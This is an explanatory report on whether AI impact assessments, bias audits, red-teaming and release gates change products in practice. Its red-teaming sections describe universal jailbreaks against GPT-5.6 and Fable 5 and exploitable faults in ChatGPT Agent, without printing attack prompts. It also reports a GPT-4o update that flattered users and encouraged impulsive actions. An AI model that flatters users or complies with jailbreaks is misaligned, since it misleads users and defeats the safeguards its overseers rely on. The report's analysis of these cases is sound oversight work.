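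A company can also weaken this power without abolishing the review, by changing the rules that reviewers apply. Google once pledged not to pursue certain technologies, including surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* reports that Google later replaced this pledge with a promise of due diligence, meant to consider what users want and social responsibility as well as international law and human rights. A reviewer could have cited the old rule to show that a project was prohibited, but would now have to argue about how much weight human rights should have against what users want.

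## Assessments required by governments

A company that runs its own reviews can rewrite the rules its reviewers apply, as Google did, but it can't repeal a law. Even so, laws that require assessments often let companies decide what a good assessment is. Scholars have studied how firms use this freedom, mainly in employment and privacy law.

### How a legal duty becomes a form

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination at work without defining it. The legal scholar Ari Waldman retells her account in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) and applies it to technology firms. Because the law is vague, an employer's lawyers and personnel staff have to work out what it requires, and they tend to treat it as a risk of being sued. They respond with things that look like compliance, such as a written policy, a complaints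 procedure and a diversity officer, and other firms copy them. Employees then use the complaints procedure before they go to court, and the staff who designed it decide what the law means in each case. Eventually, judges accept the procedure as evidence that the employer didn't discriminate.

Nobody in this sequence has to act in bad faith. Each person does an ordinary job, and the result is symbolic compliance.

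The last step is the easiest to check, because judges publish their reasons. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) analysed 1,024 federal court opinions on job discrimination from 1965 to 1999 in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*. They recorded "deference" whenever a judge treated an employer's policy or procedure as a sign of fairness without examining whether it worked, or despite evidence that it didn't. In one case, the employer's policy told a worker to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser. The court acknowledged the problem but still ruled for the employer, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do".

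In the district courts, where cases start, judges deferred in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. Each policy or procedure that a judge deferred to was associated with a drop of about two thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything. For an employee with a 43% chance, the sample average, that would mean a chance of about 20%. Procedures that judges had not examined helped employers almost as much as those they had examined and found adequate.

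A judge might decide for the employer first and mention the procedure afterwards. Krieger and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, but two of their results suggest it isn't the whole explanation. The link was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It also held for a type of early ruling in which judges aren't allowed to draw inferences against the employee. A third possibility is that employers with procedures really did discriminate less, so some judges reached the right answer without checking.

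The same thing could happen with AI. If a customer with an allergy sued the supermarket over its meal assistant, the company could show the court an impact assessment that listed "allergic reaction" as a harm. The assessment would show that someone had noticed the harm, but the court would still have to ask whether anyone had built the allergy check.

Some duties did change workplaces. Krieger and colleagues cite earlier research in which agreements that held employers accountable for targets and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities increased their numbers in management. Diversity training and diversity evaluations did little. The practitioners who helped Madaio and colleagues write a checklist feared that teams would game numerical targets. That risk is real, but duties without targets seem to have achieved less.

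### Privacy reviews that never stopped anyone

Waldman interviewed engineers, lawyers and privacy staff to see whether the same thing was happening in privacy law. A privacy impact assessment is supposed to identify threats to people, compare alternatives and choose safeguards. Several professionals said that companies' programmes often concentrated on threats to the company, such as fines and bad publicity. One former Google employee remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead." Another former engineer thought the privacy staff hadn't wanted to get in the way. Waldman's later article *Privacy, Practice, and Performance* adds that people who repeatedly complete such assessments come to think that privacy law consists of filling out documents.

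Regulators can also accept the form as evidence. In 2011, Google settled a privacy case with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and agreed to have an independent outsider assess its privacy programme roughly every two years. The assessor could rely on what Google's managers asserted, whereas an auditor would have examined the evidence and drawn conclusions from it. In the first report, in 2012, the assessor concluded that Google had a process for identifying privacy risks, in words that closely followed the FTC's order, and cited Google's own answers to the assessor's questions as evidence. The full report, which the public can't see, may contain more, because Waldman worked from a redacted version.

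These interviews show how symbolic compliance happens inside technology firms, but not how common it is, because Waldman spoke to a fairly small number of people, some about jobs they had left. Waldman also says that many companies take their privacy procedures seriously.

### When a vague law did change practice

Edelman's theory leaves open the conditions under which symbolic structures might be effective, a question that *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) raises in discussing Edelman's book. Research on privacy officers suggests an answer. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers had named as leaders. They later extended the work to five countries, with scores of interviews that also included engineers, lawyers, campaigners and regulators, according to *Bamberger, Mulligan talk 'Privacy on the Ground'*,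 a report by the IAPP, the privacy profession's trade association.

Their conclusion is almost the reverse of Edelman's. *Privacy on the Ground*, the book from the five-country study, found the strongest privacy practices at companies in the United States and Germany, the countries with the most ambiguous rules. Companies in France and Spain, where the rules were more detailed, tended to focus on compliance processes. A vague duty can give a privacy officer influence if an active regulator might punish something that no rule explicitly forbids. The company can't protect itself by completing a form, so executives need someone who can judge what the regulator and the public will tolerate, and that person gets a say in product design.

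Both accounts may be right, because a vague law gives power to whoever interprets it. In Edelman's cases, the employer's own staff interpreted the law and the courts accepted their interpretation. In the cases Bamberger and Mulligan describe, a regulator also interpreted the law, and the company's privacy officer was senior enough to be heard.

However, the officers were chosen as leaders and were describing their own work, so the interviews show what good companies can do rather than what companies usually do. The five countries also differ in many ways besides how vague their laws are. Waldman (2017), in *Designing Without Privacy*, accepts that powerful privacy officers pushed companies to take privacy seriously, but argues that they can't make it part of everyday engineering by themselves. An officer can describe a thorough policy to an interviewer even if engineers several levels down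 experience it as boxes to tick.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is more specific. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions to have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

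The main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US enforcement agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 requires the ratio to be measured, but it sets no minimum and requires no change to the tool's design. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though the figure might help someone sue under another one.

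Few employers published even the measurement. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report found that more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use software to track applications.

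Much of that software may fall outside the law. Local Law 144 covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, the employer must rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion or use it to overrule a human conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this definition, and don't have to publish the decision. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or has decided that the law doesn't apply. This is an example of Edelman's first step, because the law's definition of the tool is vague.

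Wright and colleagues collected 13 distinct audit reports that employers had published, and 96% of the impact ratios in them were above 0.8. But Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that an employer with a poor result has a reason to withhold it, so the published audits probably make the tools look fairer than they are. Many applicants also don't state their race or sex, and the invented numbers below show why this matters.

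| Invented case | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio for women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only applicants who stated their sex | 100 of 200 (50%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 0.90 |
| All applicants, including 200 who didn't | 145 of 300 (48%) | 105 of 300 (35%) | 0.72 |

The second row shows the result if the other 200 applicants were half men and half women, and the tool advanced 45 of these men and 15 of these women. An auditor who sees only the first row would report no problem. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data of this kind, they found that many audited tools could fall below four fifths, though this doesn't prove that the tools do.

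It is even harder to learn whether an audit led anyone to change a tool. Comparing ratios from one year to the next requires the old audits, but Gerchick and colleagues noticed that employers and auditors often overwrote them by posting new ones at the same web address. The team had to save its own copies. Even if the ratios differ, the mix of applicants may have changed while the tool stayed the same.

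### Who checked the audits

In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the responsible city agency had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Because these companies had published audits, they were probably among the more compliant.

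For everyone else, the agency mostly waited for complaints. When the state's auditors called the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls did not reach the agency. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the hotline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

The agency agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Citing limited resources, it declined to research why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. It also said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak reassurance because its hotline misdirected three quarters of the test complaints. The counts come from the Comptroller, but the two accounts of the review come from a law firm and a consultancy that sell help with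 compliance, so both have some interest in making the risk to employers sound serious.

Enforcement may now be getting stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client note from the law firm WilmerHale, describes an agency that is generally more aggressive, with more money and staff and a commissioner who used to work at the FTC. If the agency turns to hiring tools, New York could gain an active regulator like the ones in Bamberger and Mulligan's stronger cases. More employers would then probably publish audits, but without a minimum ratio they still wouldn't have to fix the tools.

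### Assessments that carry consequences

Canada's federal government requires a department to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before automating a decision about someone, such as whether to grant a benefit. The answers produce a score that places the system in one of four levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision, so a high score rules out a fully automated design. Neither Microsoft's template nor Local Law 144 does this by itself. However, the department answers the questions about its own system and has a reason to keep the score low. The government publishes completed assessments, but they show only the final answers, so readers can't tell from them what the department would have built without the questionnaire.

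The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also applies to private companies. Before an organisation uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk, it must write a data protection impact assessment. If it can't reduce the risk, it must consult the regulator, which can forbid the project. This gives the regulator a chance to act before any harm occurs, but only if the organisation admits that a high risk remains. Organisations don't have to publish these assessments, so outsiders rarely know what an assessment changed.

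An exception to the deference that Krieger and colleagues recorded came in 2020, when the Court of Appeal in England ruled on a challenge by a Cardiff resident, Ed Bridges, to South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. The police had written an assessment under British data protection law, which followed the European rules. The judges found it inadequate, partly because the police had wrongly assumed that scanning faces in a crowd didn't infringe people's right to privacy. They also found that the police hadn't done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court declared that the police had acted unlawfully, but it didn't order anyone to change the software.

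Environmental assessment has a much longer history, and its record is not especially encouraging. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1989 that the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 allows an agency to go ahead with a damaging project once it has properly described the damage. In 2004, Matthew Cashmore and colleagues reviewed research from several countries and concluded that environmental assessments had only a limited influence on whether authorities approved projects and how developers designed them, mainly because the assessments were poorly connected to the decisions they were supposed to inform. The reviewers suspected that slower effects, such as what organisations learn over time, might be larger, but nobody had measured them well.

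### San José's camera pilot

Local Law 144 and Canada's directive apply mainly to organisations that use AI systems, many of which buy them from someone else. These organisations can refuse a product, restrict its use or ask for a different one, but they usually can't retrain the model. An assessment in San José, California, shows how much an organisation in this position can change, and what led it to do so.

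In July 2023, the city council told staff to find out whether object detection software could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. The city mounted cameras on a vehicle that periodically drove through one district. Software companies used the images to train their systems to recognise potholes, blocked bike lanes and illegal dumping, but also tents and vehicles that people lived in.

The city's digital privacy office was already working on an impact assessment with researchers at Data & Society, a research institute. Many residents told Young and Kneese (*The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, 2025) that they feared the city would use the software to penalise homeless people instead of helping them find housing. Residents asked what the technology was for, and whether the city was doing enough about high rents and long waiting lists for shelters. They did want the city to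 work on road safety.

While the assessment was under way, *The Guardian* revealed the pilot on its front page, and public anger quickly followed. The city then dropped lived-in vehicles and encampments from its goals and focused on road safety.

This was a substantial design change, and the timing suggests that the newspaper article caused it. Young and Kneese agree, although they work for the institute that ran the assessment and had reason to credit the assessment instead. The article raised many of the same concerns that residents had raised, but got a much stronger response from the city. In terms of the five steps, the assessment identified the harm and helped produce an alternative, and press coverage got the change accepted. The city might have reached the same decision more slowly without the article, since it had planned to use residents' views before adopting the technology more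 widely.

The change also applies only to San José's request. The companies had already trained their models on the city's images, and another city could ask them to detect tents.

Young and Kneese recommend that assessors report directly to senior decision-makers, hold some sessions in public and work with journalists or campaigners. City staff told them that an earlier or more public assessment could have answered some of the concerns in the article. But assessors often depend on the organisation for access to the system, and it may refuse access if it expects press coverage. Ethicists who work inside companies face much the same problem.

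### Legal duties in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act goes further than most of these laws because it also binds developers. For systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, developers must identify and manage risks throughout the system's life, and reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible. Public bodies and some private users must also assess how such a system will affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. Even on the original timetable, companies would have been under these duties for only four months by now, which is too short a time to show whether products changed.

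In the United States, legislators have introduced many bills but passed few, and most of the bills address particular uses or industries, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). Companies sometimes introduce assessments before the law requires them. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024) studied 107 assessments at an audio-streaming company that had introduced central requirements in 2021, partly to prepare for future laws. The company's form included a question about whether teams had made any changes to address potential harms, which goes further than Microsoft's template.

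The newest federal arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. AI companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, published by Reuters this month, reports that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027.

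The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before they must know what standards the auditors will apply. This lets them influence early on what an audit involves, much as employers did under the Civil Rights Act. If the companies publish the auditors' first reports, these should show whether the auditors tested the controls themselves or relied on what the company told them, as Google's privacy assessor did in 2012.

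## Red-teaming and the fixes that follow it

Red teams test the product itself, so their findings can be unusually concrete. If the supermarket's meal assistant gives testers a recipe containing bleach, engineers have a specific fault to try to fix. But the finding can still be dropped at several points before anything changes.

Companies often red-team in confidential settings, as *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* explains, so researchers have to rely on interviews. The most useful interviews on what happens to the findings come from China, where Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, spoke to 17 people who test generative AI or work closely with testers. More than half had less than a year's experience of red-teaming, so the study is better evidence of how junior testers see the process than of what their managers were thinking.

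### How a finding gets lost

Before red-teaming starts, someone decides what the testers should look for. One interviewee checked a social media company's comment-writing system against a list of keywords, and another tested a government chatbot using a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms. A recipe containing bleach would pass either test unless "bleach" was on the list. Time limits can also narrow a test. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) found that some testers with limited time kept attacking the same weak spot because it easily produced harmful answers.

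The fault may also not appear every time. Suppose the assistant suggests something dangerous in one of every 100 attempts with the same ingredients. A tester who tries them 50 times has this chance of seeing the fault at least once:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

So even this patient tester would probably report nothing.

Once testers find a fault, someone has to judge how much it matters. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that conventional security faults are usually easy to reproduce and grade. When a chatbot gives a harmful answer, testers may not know why it happened or how often it will recur, and people may disagree about whether the answer is harmful at all. In one of the Chinese cases, testers got weather software to produce fake disaster reports. Managers at first thought the reports might work as social media promotion,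 but later they were furious and ordered the testers to stop.

Someone then has to fix the fault. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and product teams are responsible for reducing them. This leaves testers free to be critical, but the people who receive their findings have a launch date to meet. Those people may also outrank the testers. In one government project that Ren and colleagues describe, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. The interviewee who worked on it also recalled a boss hinting, on the fifth day of testing, that the testers should let the defending team win.

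Even a willing owner may be unable to fix a fault that testers find. The testers of the weather software found a way to pause the sensors linked to it, but the weakness lay in the system's architecture and the defending team could not fix it. Eleven interviewees described testing that began only after the software was built, and four described testing just before public release, when a basic redesign costs most.

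Someone should repeat the test after a fix. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets past a model's safeguards for many different forbidden requests. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but that a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking how well the final version worked.

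Finally, the company decides what to publish. Feffer and colleagues studied six red-teaming exercises, mostly by large AI companies, and found published examples of harmful behaviour for only three. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reviewed 228 works on red-teaming and found that some included the testers' full instructions, while others didn't describe the instructions at all.

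### Microsoft's 100 products

By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five cases. Testers got an image-reading model to produce illegal content, built an automated phone scammer from a language model, checked how a chatbot treated people in distress, looked for gender stereotypes in an image generator, and broke into a video-processing service through an outdated component.

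The paper reports a fix only for the video service, whose engineers updated the component and isolated it from the network. That is a standard repair for a well-known kind of fault, but no equivalent exists for a chatbot that responds badly to someone's grief. The paper describes no change to the chatbot, only guidelines for future testers that Microsoft was still developing.

The best-known account of red-teaming at scale, a paper by Microsoft's testers, gives readers very little information about what 80 operations changed. It mentions a fix in only one of its five cases. That can't be read as a fix rate, because the testers wrote the paper to pass on lessons about testing, and product teams may have repaired the other faults without the paper mentioning it.

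Bullwinkel and colleagues' clearest evidence that red-teaming affected a model is their description of "break-fix cycles", in which Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of red-teaming and mitigation for a wide range of harms. They warn that a mitigation can introduce new risks, which is a good reason to repeat the whole test instead of just the attack that succeeded.

### Repairs after government testing

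In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described faults they had fixed after government testers found them. The testers came from UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two faults in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Together they could have let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The testers at first thought the faults were useless to an attacker, and learned otherwise only by combining them with another kind of attack. CAISI's attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the faults within one business day.

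UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on its safeguards against biological misuse. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to change how it enforced its policies, and some to further train its classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect harmful requests or answers. It is unclear how many reports led to no change. According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Universal attacks then required sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack succeeded.

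Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports similar repairs to the company's classifiers before and after release. After the testers developed a universal jailbreak that the classifiers missed, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness, rather than only patching that jailbreak.

The UK's AI Security Institute and NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, endorsed these accounts, welcoming the collaboration and referring readers to the companies' posts. That makes it hard to doubt that the repairs happened, but the details come from the companies, and neither reported how often the attacks succeeded after the repairs.

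### One attack before and after a fix

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with a family of models in July, gives such a rate. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It then tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and measured how many tasks the model solved.

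| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, with blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, with the original safeguards | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after additional mitigations | 0% |

The first two rows show that the jailbreak hardly affected the model's skill, so an attacker who got past the safeguards would have had almost all of the model's ability. The original safeguards stopped 88% of what the jailbreak could otherwise have achieved (73.0 of 83.0 percentage points), and the additional mitigations stopped the rest.

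This is good evidence that a finding led to a fix and that the fix worked against the attack OpenAI built it to stop, but much weaker evidence that it would work against the next one. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate each one before launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. Its testers could see the safeguards' exact rules and got instant feedback on what the classifiers had flagged, so a criminal would probably need longer to find one.

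Four private testing firms also had access from 3 June, and OpenAI reports that it mitigated all their findings before launch. The new safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, but OpenAI acknowledges that they can also hinder harmless users. Users can retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

### A fault whose severity was disputed

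Anthropic had to fix a fault in the safeguards of its Fable 5 model that it considered minor. Before the model's release on 9 June 2026, government, private and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards, and according to Anthropic, none had found a universal jailbreak. But researchers at Amazon found a narrower method that got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

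The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on 12 June. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the method exposed only routine defensive work. In the company's tests, many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration.

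Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

If Anthropic was right about the severity, this finding changed the product but did little to reduce harm, since attackers could get the same help from other models. If the government was right to worry, Anthropic fixed a real problem within three weeks, despite considering it minor, because someone outside the company had the power to insist.

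No agreed standard existed for settling the question. Anthropic has since published a draft five-level scale, developed with partners including Amazon. It rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing gets the lowest level, whatever its other scores. This rule is reasonable, but it also favours Anthropic's side of the Fable 5 dispute. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but can't lower it, which should make it harder to downplay a serious finding shortly before launch.

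### What kinds of change follow

These accounts contain several kinds of design change, though none in which testers persuaded a company to build a different product.

| Change | What it could mean for the meal assistant | Published example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software repair | Engineers close a hole that exposes customers' accounts | OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent |
| Added filter | A separate program blocks recipes containing poisons | Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 |
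| Further training | The model learns to refuse ingredients that aren't food | Bullwinkel and colleagues describe repeated rounds on Phi-3 |
| Restricted feature | The assistant stops suggesting meals for babies | OpenAI reserves the most sensitive cybersecurity help for vetted users |
| Changed concept | Customers choose from foods the shop sells instead of typing | None |

The restriction on GPT-5.6 is a weaker example than the others, because OpenAI presents it as part of a general policy on powerful models and doesn't trace it to a particular red-team finding.

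The fix in the last row would protect customers best from the bleach recipe, because nobody could enter bleach. It would also be easy to adopt before anyone had built the text box. But two weeks before launch, a filter is much quicker, and the engineers can add it without reopening decisions that other people have approved.

Release pressure affected one choice of safeguard at Anthropic. The company launched Fable 5 with a very broad filter on biology questions and narrowed it afterwards. Anthropic explains that waiting for much more progress on safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. OpenAI similarly strengthened the filters around GPT-5.6 first, then invested more in training the model itself for its next major model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

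So late testing seems to favour added safeguards, with deeper changes coming in a later model, if at all. The evidence is only suggestive. Companies rarely announce products they dropped or redesigned at an early stage, and a general-purpose model has no narrow product concept to change, so a filter may often be the right fix. Ordinary users, rather than attackers, prompted the closest thing to a redesign in Ren and colleagues' interviews. A team building a therapy chatbot shortened its psychological questionnaires because people became impatient or anxious when an AI system gave them the full versions.

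### Whether red-teaming is mainly for show

Feffer and colleagues reviewed 104 research papers as well as the six exercises. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Companies proposed mitigations that ranged from finished work to ideas, and no standard required them to report whether things had improved. Feffer and colleagues conclude that offering red-teaming as the answer to every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safe without protecting them much. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) develops this criticism, arguing that whenever somebody raises a concern about AI, a company can point to its red-teaming as proof that it is already acting.

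A release after red-teaming doesn't prove that the exercise was theatre, because the company may have fixed what mattered. Feffer and colleagues also worked from public accounts and accept that companies may do more in private. In every exercise they studied, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests had apparently missed. They mainly object that outsiders can't tell a company that fixed its faults from one that only found them. In an interview with Ren and colleagues, an engineer at an online retailer described the second kind of company, saying the firm aimed to be the "second least" compliant on AI safety because regulators were unlikely to single it out and stricter safety would spoil the customer experience.

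Repeated tests by the same outside body show improvement, which is the best reply to the critics. For certain kinds of malicious request, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Effort is a better measure than whether one repaired attack still works, because it includes the search for a new attack. It also fits Bullwinkel and colleagues' view that no system will ever be fully secure, and that the realistic aim is to make an attack take more effort than it is worth.

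However, the two models differ in many ways, so we can't tell from the 40-fold figure how much of the improvement came from red-teaming. The institute also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, and some models had stronger safeguards than others. A model can also do better on one kind of test and worse on another. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra resists jailbreaks, including those found in earlier rounds of testing, much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that its written reasoning has become less useful for detecting misbehaviour.

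The evidence suggests that red-teaming at the leading AI companies leads to real fixes, at least for the deliberate misuse that government testers focus on. The evidence is much weaker for companies that no outsider tests and for harms to people who use a product normally.

### What a report has to contain

Feffer and colleagues list questions for anyone planning or reporting a red-teaming exercise. The questions cover which version the team tested, which safeguards were already in place, how much risk was acceptable, who is in charge of the fix and how they will check that it works. An outsider mainly needs to know what the company tested, what it found, what it changed and what it left unchanged.

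A useful report on the meal assistant could be short. With invented numbers, it might record that testers entered 500 household products into the version planned for launch and got 20 dangerous recipes. It would then record that, after the team added a filter, the same 500 products produced none and 500 new ones produced three, and that the supermarket launched without fixing those three faults. Retesting the old products shows whether the filter fixed the known faults, and testing new ones shows whether it also works on other products.

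| Account | Tested | Found | Changed | Left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Over 100 products, with five cases described | One weakness per case, mostly without rates | A fix in one case | A general warning that security work never ends |
| OpenAI, on GPT-5.6's automated test | Safeguards against universal jailbreaks | An attack with a 10.0% success rate | "Additional mitigations", after which the rate was 0% | UK AISI's expectation of similar jailbreaks |
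| Anthropic, on Fable 5 | The method Amazon reported | Several software vulnerabilities and one demonstration | A new classifier that blocks over 99% of cases | A small remainder and more false alarms |

Companies have a fair reason to withhold the details of an attack, since publishing them would help the next attacker. That reason doesn't apply to success rates, the type of fix or the areas nobody tested. Feffer and colleagues add that publishing the cost of an exercise would be fairly safe and would show outside groups whether they could afford to run one.

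## Safety tests that can delay or stop a release

None of the six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied led a company to withhold its model. Release gates are supposed to make withholding a model possible by setting rules, before the test results come in, for what would stop a launch. The largest AI developers have written such rules for their most capable models. In 2026, OpenAI delayed one model after testing it and cancelled another.

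### How a gate works

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The April 2025 version covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up the development of more AI. For each, it defines two levels of capability. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one at the "Critical" level could open new routes. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

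OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. The model can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. Models at the High level need strong safeguards before release, while Critical models also need them during development because they could do damage or be stolen before release.

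These thresholds measure what a model is able to do. A gate can also test how a model tends to behave, like the supermarket's rule that its meal assistant must give no dangerous recipe in 10,000 test requests. Passing that test is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the true rate were three dangerous recipes in 10,000 requests, the assistant would still pass one time in 20:

(1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 5%

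At that rate, 100,000 requests a day would produce about 30 dangerous recipes. This also assumes that customers' requests resemble the test requests.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and the safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. Anthropic's equivalent rules are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026.

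| Part of the gate | OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Anthropic's policy (February 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Danger | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves AI | Catastrophic risks, including biological and chemical weapons and AI that automates AI research |
| Threshold | High and Critical capability | Capability levels, plus regular published reports on the remaining risk |
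| Safeguards | Before release at High, and during development at Critical | Measures Anthropic plans to take alone, and stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry |
| Who decides | Company leaders, whom a board committee can overrule | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, under the board |
| Way round the rule | OpenAI may relax it if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Anthropic no longer promises to stop if its rivals carry on |

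In both companies, the executives who want to launch a product also decide whether it is safe enough. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that the chief executive, Sam Altman, once wrongly said the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. If Murati is right, a safety review can fail even without a written exception, because staff believe that someone has properly waived it.

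### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update did well on automated tests and that a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off.

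OpenAI had no test for flattery, so it had only the testers' impression, and no measurement, to weigh against the good results. The company launched the update, began withdrawing it within days, and later called the launch the wrong decision. The update had been validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The trial with users had much the same weakness, which may be why it didn't reveal the problem.

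The Preparedness Framework couldn't have stopped this launch, because flattery isn't one of the three dangers it covers. Testers had noticed a problem and the company had the power to act, but it had no rule for how much weight to give a vague warning. OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement rather than a score. The withdrawal reduced harm, but only after the public had found the fault.

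### Slowing down Astra

After a capability test, OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Every earlier model had stayed at High or below.

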